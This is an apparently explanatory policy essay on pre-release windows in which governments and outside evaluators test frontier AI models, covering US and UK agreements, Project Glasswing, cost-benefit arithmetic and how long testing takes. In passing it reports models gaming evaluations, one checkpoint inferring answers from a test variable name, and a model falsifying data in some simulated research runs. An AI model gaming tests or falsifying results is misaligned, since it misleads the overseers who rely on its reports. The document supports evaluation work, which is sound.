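# Sharing AI models with governments and outside evaluators before release: why a waiting period is proposed and what it requires

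## What is a pre-release sharing window?

A pre-release sharing window is a period in which the company that trained an AI model (the developer) lets government bodies or independent testing organisations (the evaluators) test it before it is released to users. Evaluators look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of those abilities. The models tested are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that roughly match or exceed the best in existence, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

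Developers and governments began to make public promises about pre-release sharing in 2023, and most of the arrangements since then have been voluntary. The documents behind them are vague about how long the window lasts.

### The four parts of a window

Any such arrangement has to settle who shares the model, who tests it, what event opens the window and what event closes it.

In a pre-release sharing window, the developer of a model shares it with governments and outside evaluators before release. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's model therefore cannot open a sharing window for it, and an evaluator who buys ordinary access on launch day is not taking part in one.

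The testers may work for a government. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most published documents use the old name. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

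A state body can bring classified knowledge. It may take people with a security clearance to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a weapon is correct, and their judgement may itself be secret. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's remit as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI's newer agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments, so staff from those other agencies presumably do most of the secret work.

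Other evaluators are private organisations. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue goals covertly. Such groups generally lack access to state secrets, but they offer specialised methods and some independence from the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside reviewers can expose blind spots in a developer's own testing. However, they can examine a model only if the developer gives them access. An outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access is called an embedded assessor. The idea of a window fits this arrangement less well, because the access isn't limited by a single launch date.

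The window opens when evaluators can send the model questions and tasks and get answers back. Developers often keep training a model until close to launch, so evaluators may receive a saved version, or checkpoint, that is older than the one released. It is unclear from the public announcements of the American agreements whether the count restarts if a better checkpoint arrives on day ten.

The window ends at release, but "release" can mean several things. Some developers first give a new model to trusted partners, a selected group of organisations. If the partners get it on 1 May and the public gets it on 1 June, a window that runs until public release is a month longer than one that ends when the partners get access. A developer's own use of the model inside the company doesn't count as public release either, so the developer can use it for months before any outsider has tested it.

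In practice, windows vary widely. Charnock and colleagues sort them into categories ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in the spring and hopes to launch it in early summer. Training has no single end date. A long first phase teaches the model to predict text, and later phases teach it to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse harmful requests. The developer may also keep a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

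Staff start using the model to write code and run experiments before anyone outside has it. This is called internal deployment, and it can begin during the later phases of training.

The developer then gives the evaluators access to a checkpoint. It normally keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own machines and lets the evaluators send prompts and read replies through an interface. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. It sometimes includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

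Safeguards can interfere with testing, because a model that refuses to explain a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators try to bring out the model's full capabilities with better prompts, software tools or further training. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is.

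The evaluators send their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond if the arrangement is voluntary. It may train the model to refuse more requests, add a classifier (a separate program that monitors conversations and blocks some of them), restrict a feature to certain customers, or conclude that the existing protections are enough. If the developer changes anything, the product will differ slightly from what the evaluators tested. A second round of tests would address this, if there is time before release.

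If the developer uses trusted partners, they get access next. A security firm might get the model weeks early so it can find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the same model to exploit them. The public gets access last. Testing may continue after that, and CAISI's agreements provide for assessment both before and after release.

In practice, steps can overlap, some developers skip the partners, and some models never reach the last step. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST says some were of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

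### Notices, reports, licences and staged releases

A sharing window is easy to confuse with other arrangements that involve a government or outside group before a developer releases a model.

In a notification, the developer tells a government that a model exists or that a training run is about to start. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes this duty to notify as the starting point for regulating frontier models and imagines it growing into a risk assessment that the developer must submit before training begins. Notification alone does not give officials a model to test.

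A report on the developer's own tests gives officials more information, but the developer runs the tests, chooses the methods and submits the results. Officials can read the results, but they cannot try a different prompt or find out whether the developer's staff tried seriously to draw out the model's capabilities. A sharing window lets officials put their own questions to the model.

Under a licence, a developer may not launch a model until an authority approves it. Belfield calls this release gate regulation. A regulator reviews independent tests and decides whether to authorise the launch. If the tests are not reassuring, it can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. A sharing window by itself gives evaluators no power to block a launch or demand changes. If they report something alarming on the last day, the developer may still launch the next morning, though it may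 feel less free to do so when the evaluator is its own government.

Staged release is probably the hardest of these to distinguish from a sharing window, because both give some outsiders early access to the model. They differ in the purpose of that access. In a staged release, trusted partners use the model for their own work. They may well find faults by chance, but they have no obligation to assess its dangers. A developer can also stage a release without any evaluator having seen the model.

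Belfield treats several of these arrangements as stages in a sequence: developers first share their own results, then independent bodies such as the government institutes run tests, and eventually regulators decide whether a model may launch. In 2024 this was a sensible guess at how regulation might grow. The United States has not followed that order. Its legal duty to report test results ended, while the voluntary access agreements continued and spread to more companies.

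### From the 2023 pledges to the CAISI agreements

Outside testing before release began a little earlier than the official promises. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions of GPT-4 before the model launched in March 2023.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), with independent experts taking part, for all major public releases of models more powerful than any then available. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. The commitments did not require the companies to give any government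 body a model, and they set no minimum time for outside testing. An Associated Press report carried by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) then created a legal duty to report on 30 October 2023. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to report their training plans, protections against theft and red-team results. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than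 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

This was a reporting duty of the kind described above, and a fairly weak one. Until official guidance on testing was issued, a company had to hand over the results of "any" red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other subjects, but it did not have to do any. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that there was still no common standard for the tests when the requirement took effect in January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. But the order called for information "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to a launch. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

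Three days after Biden signed the order, governments and companies discussed testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), complained that until then only the developers had tested their new models, which overlooks the GPT-4 case. He announced a "landmark agreement" to test models before their release. The agreed text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is milder. In it, ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognised the importance of working together on tests, which "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". China, which had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, is not on the list.

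A week later, a British ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023), used firmer language, referring to commitments from the companies to allow pre-deployment testing by the new UK institute. The three official descriptions of this promise differ in strength, and none specifies a number of days.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that this wider group included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) quotes their commitment to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training", which puts some of the assessment well before the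 final weeks. The commitments refer to external evaluation, but they left the duty to assess with the companies themselves, and a company could satisfy the timing clause without giving an outsider any set period with the model.

The US government formalized its access to models in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release" and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the British institute. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. This arrangement comes closer to defining a sharing window than any other early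 document, since it identifies the developers, the evaluator and the closing event. However, "prior to" does not specify how long before release the institute would receive a model, which could be two months or an afternoon.

The new administration changed the institute's name and tone more than its method. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," the commerce secretary said in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI's remit kept the testing and the voluntary agreements with developers, but narrowed their focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and added the assessment of foreign systems.

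On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new remit. The agreements allow evaluators from across the government to test models before public release. NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough for rapid response to advances in AI, and its announcement does not specify a minimum period. Meta still had no such agreement in June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models too (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

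By then President Trump had signed the June 2026 order, which called for a voluntary framework of early government access and did specify a length of time, up to 30 days. Meanwhile, the centre that had built up the practice was losing people. The director it hired in April 2026 left within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

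## Why test a model before release rather than afterwards?

Supporters of a waiting period argue that some releases cannot be undone, that outsiders should check the claims of a company that profits from launching, that governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that developers do not, and that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get the same model. They have to show that testing first makes a difference, because testing after release would give governments and outside groups more time, delay no launches, and cover the actual product instead of an earlier checkpoint.

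### Releases that cannot be undone

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. After such an open-weight release, the developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or add a classifier. Users can also train the refusals out of the model, which takes far less computing power than the original training did. If someone discovers a month later that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, they can warn people but cannot take the model away. Only a test before publication can reveal the problem while the developer can still withhold the weights.

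The argument for testing before release is weaker for models that stay on machines the developer controls, as the most capable versions of ChatGPT and Claude do, because the developer can change or withdraw them after launch. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) recounts how Anthropic shut down its Claude Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on them, and brought Fable back weeks later with tighter guardrails. Testing a hosted model first therefore prevents only the harm that would occur before the developer reacts. That harm could still be large, since a thief who has used a model to steal a hospital's records keeps them even if the model is withdrawn. Its size depends on how quickly someone would have noticed the problem after launch.

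However, a waiting period delays every model, including the many that turn out to be harmless. Meanwhile, the developer loses revenue and its users go without a better tool. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that developers often measure model cycles in months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A fixed time limit prevents delays that long and lets the developer know when the wait will end. But even a month is a large part of a product's life if its successor is due in four or five months.

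Developers may also lose ground to foreign rivals. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, reportedly told President Trump in May 2026 that even a voluntary review could slow American developers and hand China the lead. The concern is most serious for open-weight models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* lists three open-weight releases within about three weeks in April 2026, from Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. None of CAISI's announced agreements covers the two Chinese companies, so an American waiting period would not cover some of the releases that are hardest to undo.

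One reply is that the delays have been small. The White House cut the period from 90 days in a draft of the June 2026 order to 30 in the signed version, a change that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says may reduce the burden on developers. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says CAISI's testing has not appreciably slowed releases. That may well be right, but outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a model, so the record so far is weak evidence of how a full month's wait would affect developers.

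### Checking the developer's claims

Before launch, the developer has seen the test results, knows what data went into training and has watched its own staff use the model, while the public has only the launch announcement. The developer also makes money by launching, so even an honest one has a reason to interpret unclear results favorably or publish the most flattering ones. Nguyen's section of *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* applies the same point to government, arguing that only the companies that build frontier models can see what those models can do, so officials cannot assess those capabilities.

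Outside evaluators can rerun the developer's tests and add their own. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that go undetected, and to make it harder for a developer to pick out its best runs. They also warn that an evaluator might leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, that the developer's staff have to supervise the work, and that a long evaluation can conflict with the release schedule. They think confidentiality agreements and limited access can probably address most of these problems.

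All of this supports outside testing, but not necessarily before release. An evaluator could expose an exaggerated safety claim a month after launch, and the embarrassment might make the developer more careful next time. Testing before release helps only if the developer would act on the result and acting later would be worse.

Free-market critics think companies already have enough reason to be careful. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, cites Anthropic, which found its Mythos model's hacking abilities in its own tests and held the model back without a government mandate. Lyons expects reputation and lawsuits to push other companies the same way. The example is a good one, and Nguyen thinks AI companies tend to see catastrophic risks everywhere, so their bias does not always favour launching. But one company's caution is weak evidence of what the least careful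 company will do. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Lyons also argues that testing would give false reassurance. A language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even developers with full access to their models cannot stop them from inventing facts. A government certificate of safety would therefore mean little. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Encode AI quotes, says there is "only so much you can do in a lab environment" with a general-purpose technology. Early approval could also make people less watchful after release, when close monitoring is most needed.

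This is a strong objection to certificates but a weaker one to testing, because evaluators do not have to declare a model safe. If they find a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the developer can fix that weakness even if others remain. If they find nothing, the result is only weak evidence of safety, and they should describe it that way. Some abilities are easier to test than others. Just Security calls cyber capability a "testable criterion", far less contested than whether a model could help build a bioweapon. Evaluators can set up a practice network and see whether the model breaks into it. If the model fails, the reason may still be that they did not draw out its full ability.

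Lyons notes that large companies can absorb the cost of government approval more easily than startups can, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quotes a similar warning that even the voluntary process in the June order could come to favour incumbents. The order limits this problem by covering only models above a threshold of cyber capability, so a startup that builds its product on someone else's model has nothing to submit. A small company that trains its own frontier model could probably pay for the tests, since training costs so much more, but it would have more trouble with the delay, because a company with one product may lack the other income that Google has while a model waits.

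### What governments know

Some dangerous abilities might go unnoticed until officials with the right clearances test the model, because a developer cannot design a test around secrets it hasn't been told. A state's weapons scientists know which steps in making a weapon usually defeat amateurs, and its intelligence agencies know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the June order, puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models pass a classified cyber threshold.

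Testing a model takes more than access to secrets, though. Nguyen thinks that the security agencies tend to see risk everywhere because they lack the technical depth to tell new AI threats from familiar ones, and that they have no established methods for testing systems whose abilities change with every update. The developers, in turn, lack the security experience to judge which dangers matter in practice. Nguyen takes this as a reason for the two to work together. The agencies' weaknesses also mean that a government's verdict on its own deserves less trust than its access to secrets might suggest.

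Secrecy makes the verdict harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. But they also work for the defence department and the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

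The more serious worry is that officials will use the tests as political leverage. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how this happened in China. The government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model's answers suited them ideologically. Loesel fears that an American administration that could delay launches might at first ask only for guardrails against cyberweapons, but eventually ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Londoño argues that the United States already has a "licensing system in disguise", in which companies do not know the standard and cannot appeal. Londoño wants Congress to replace it with a process set out in law.

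Not all of these critics reject testing before release. Loesel wants CAISI to continue its voluntary evaluations, and cites a proposal in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) for developers to share models with important new abilities a few weeks before launch. But Loesel opposes giving the government the power to block a release. A rule that starts every testing period on published terms and ends it on a fixed date, whatever the results, would meet much of this objection. It would also leave officials unable to stop a launch they had good reason to fear.

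Frazier and Rozenshtein give the fullest reply to the critics. They concede that a developer that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't, that officials who help choose early users can favor some companies over others, and that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because the cyber threat is serious and the likely alternative is worse. Without a settled process, they argue, the government would still get access through private deals, and it would write rules in a panic after a major attack. They also suggest that businesses may adopt untested models more slowly, in which case some testing could speed up the use of AI.

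They wrote this a week before the president signed the order. The export controls on Anthropic's models came later in June, so a voluntary process on paper did not prevent the improvised intervention they feared. Just Security thinks the order's main flaw is that it is voluntary. Londoño would presumably answer that the controls show the order was hardly voluntary in practice.

### Giving defenders a head start

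Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over any computer running a certain program. Publishing it immediately would alert attackers as well as users, but if the researcher kept quiet, users would remain exposed to anyone hostile who found the same flaw. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, researchers report the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who write a patch to repair the code, and publish the details later. By convention they wait 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. The deadline also discourages maintainers from ignoring the report.

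Giving everyone a model that is very good at finding software flaws is rather like publishing all the flaws it can find before anyone has written the patches. Giving it first to trusted partners who maintain important software can allow them time to write those patches.

Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would not make the model generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Instead, it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,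 and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

Maintainers had patched those two flaws before the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets people check later that the company already knew of it. Project Glasswing was a staged release rather than a sharing window, but it is the best available evidence on whether a head start helps.

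Partners quickly found more flaws than they could fix. An update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with another Claude model. Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, patched flaws more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them and knew of patches for 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

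Most reported flaws were still unpatched in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models, including Mythos, find in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of which no outside firm had checked, and had released fixes for 629, or about 12 per cent.

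How bad that is depends on what one counts. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure". According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, while the higher count of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without necessarily replying to the report. Most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. Neither count includes repairs that Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products.

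Those private results may be much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of Anthropic's partners and doesn't show how many flaws were repaired. Some may also be less serious than they sound. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examines open-source flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but these ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

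VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November, and attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect attackers to have exploited few flaws if the head start had worked and maintainers had patched the software in time.

A 30-day window is enough to repair some important programs but leaves many others exposed. Six weeks after the Glasswing announcement, open-source maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. The June order gives the first period to the government and then gives trusted partners the model, without specifying how long they have it before the public does. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Most private defenders would still do their work in the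 partner phase, so the length of that phase probably matters more to them than the 30 days.

A patch also does nothing until somebody installs it. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to create a "cybersecurity window of opportunity", but doubts that places like school districts and water treatment plants can use it, since many of them struggle with basic security. The window can also end early if other developers catch up. Researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos's reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight models, and Anthropic expected many companies to build equally capable models soon. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports from January 2027. Maintainers will therefore have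 to work faster even if the developer holds the model back.

A head start also favours whoever gets it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that organisations outside the chosen group may be less prepared for new attacks, and the Federation of American Scientists complains that the June order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. There is a reasonable case for giving very large companies early access, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of people who never had access to the model. But that case only covers work on products that others depend on, and doesn't justify letting the same company use the model to get ahead in unrelated business.

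Defenders might keep an advantage even if the public release isn't delayed. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked all 50 for people outside the programme, 46 for those with defensive access and none for those with permission to carry out authorised attacks. If such safeguards hold up against determined attackers, a developer can release a model to everyone while only defenders get the less restricted version. This test doesn't establish that they do. The approach also can't work for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

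### When is a 30-day delay worth it?

An example with invented numbers shows how the costs and benefits fit together. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model has a serious flaw that its developer has missed. Outside testers have a 50 per cent chance of finding that flaw if it exists. Finding it before release averts $5 billion of harm. The expected benefit of testing is then:

0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $50 million

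Spread over 30 days, that is about $1.7 million a day. The waiting period pays for itself if each day of delay costs less than that, ignoring the cost of the tests.

The next table changes one input at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Break-even cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $50 million | $1.7 million |
| Chance of a missed flaw is 0.2% | $5 million | $0.17 million |
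| Testers have a 10% chance of finding it | $10 million | $0.33 million |
| Harm averted is $50 billion | $500 million | $16.7 million |
| Public release slips by 60 days | $50 million | $0.83 million |

The 60-day case is realistic under the June order. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay before public release can exceed the government's 30 days. But if the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own final checks anyway, the window adds only ten days and the break-even cost rises to $5 million a day.

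The chance of a missed flaw and the size of the harm are the least certain inputs. Serious AI disasters have been too rare to give a useful average, and a single very bad one could outweigh hundreds of harmless launches. The evaluators' success rate is easier to study, since a developer could plant known weaknesses in a model and see how many they find. Developers can also estimate the revenue they lose from a day's delay. This differs from the loss to society, because some customers will keep using the old model or buy from a competitor, and lose only the extra benefit they would have got from the new one.

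False reassurance could cancel the benefit of the window. Without a window, the expected harm is 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million. If the developer relaxes its own checks because it expects outsiders to catch mistakes, and the chance of a missed flaw doubles to 4 per cent, testers who catch half the flaws only bring the expected harm back to $100 million. A head start on patching would increase the benefit. If it averted another $30 million of harm, the break-even cost in the original example would rise from $1.7 million to about $2.7 million a day.

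For a hosted model, $5 billion probably overstates the harm that testing before release would avert, because the developer can still act after launch. If the developer could prevent 80 per cent of that harm by withdrawing or repairing the model, testing first would avert only the remaining $1 billion, and the break-even cost would fall to about $330,000 a day. Developers cannot withdraw open weights after release, so the full $5 billion counts. Open weights are also harder to test, because testers must consider what the model could do after strangers have retrained it, and their chance of finding the flaw may be lower than 50 per cent.

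Even for open-weight models, how much harm a delay prevents depends on what else people can download. If a model with the same dangerous ability is already public, holding a new one back for a month prevents very little, however good the testers are.

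## How long must the window be, and what access must come with it?

In the worked example above, outside testers had an even chance of finding a hidden flaw. Their real chance depends on how long they have the model, how closely they can examine it and how much the developer tells them about it. An evaluator who already has a suitable test can learn something useful in a few days. Drawing out what a new model can do may take a month, and a trial with human volunteers can take longer.

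### What fills the time

Evaluators start by connecting the model to their own software and running tests they have used before, but those tests may no longer be hard enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps partly because its training data included old flaws. OpenAI therefore also built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the training data ended.

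Tests also contain mistakes, and finding them takes time. OpenAI retired a test of protein binding partly because some checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software. In another test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, but experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a medical test 19 days after launch because it had set up the test incorrectly. An outside group with a week is at least as likely to make such mistakes and has less time to catch them.

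Much of the remaining time goes to elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, lists what developers reported doing for their 2025 models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at a hacking task, and Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. For machine-learning research, Google used both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each set totaling about 32 hours. Evaluators have to try both because a model that tends to lose track of a long task may do better with many short runs, while one that plans well may do better with a few long ones.

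Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can also try again. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, it has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72).

Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. When Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who did only 100 runs would see no falsified data about 84 per cent of the time. Finding none in 100 runs rules out only rates above roughly 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

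Human trials are the slowest evaluations. To learn whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit volunteers, give some the model and others only the internet, and wait for the experiments to finish. Evaluators can rarely complete such a trial with a new model before its release. Comparisons with experts are easier, because researchers can collect the experts' answers before the model exists. OpenAI had 12 people with doctorates take a test of 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and it can compare each new model's score with theirs.

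Evaluators then read the transcripts to check whether a shortcut raised a score or a broken tool lowered it. They also discuss their findings with the developer, whose staff may know that an odd result came from the test interface or may have got a different result themselves. Retesting after any change takes more time.

### A month compared with a week

The next table divides a 20-day window among these tasks and shows how much of each might still be done in a five-day window. The figures are invented, and they are in business days and exclude human trials.

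| Work | 20-day window | 5-day window | What testers lose in the shorter window |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Connecting the model and running familiar tests | 2 | 1 | Very little |
| Adapting tests and fixing mistakes in them | 4 | 1 | Tests designed for this model's new abilities |
| Elicitation | 5 | 1 | Better tools, further training and most long attempts |
| Repeated runs and attacks on the safeguards | 4 | 1 | Rare behaviour and attacks that take days to develop |
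| Reading transcripts and analysing results | 2 | 0.5 | Checks on most of the surprising scores |
| Discussion with the developer and retesting | 3 | 0.5 | A second round after the developer changes something |

Charnock and colleagues similarly think evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, using public tests and simple prompts. That is usually too little time to design new methods, build tools for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. Interruptions also use up a larger share of a short window. If the connection to the model breaks for two days, a 20-day evaluation loses 10 per cent of its time and a five-day evaluation loses 40 per cent.

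More staff and computing power can make up for some of this. Apollo ran its research task at least 30,000 times in three days with Astra because OpenAI let it send a very large number of requests on two of those days. But adding machines can't speed up every step, because evaluators have to see a test fail before they can repair it and read the first results before they know which follow-up is worth running.

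### A European minimum and an American maximum

The European Union has the most specific standard, in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of its Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code) commits them to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" (about four weeks) as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

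Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement for most evaluations, but it is a flexible minimum. Under the EU Code, the right length depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. A developer could argue that a week is enough to repeat a familiar test, and an evaluator could ask for two months to try a new one.

The commitment also covers the developer's own testers. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. The code's example of a proper search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

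The June 2026 order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a three-day window would also satisfy it. Any 30 consecutive days contain between 20 and 22 business days, before subtracting public holidays, so a developer that gave the US government the full period would usually just meet the European minimum. That minimum protects evaluators from having to rush. A government could also set a maximum, as the US does, to protect developers from an open-ended delay. One way to do both is to fix the window at exactly 20 business days for every covered model.

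### How long developers have given

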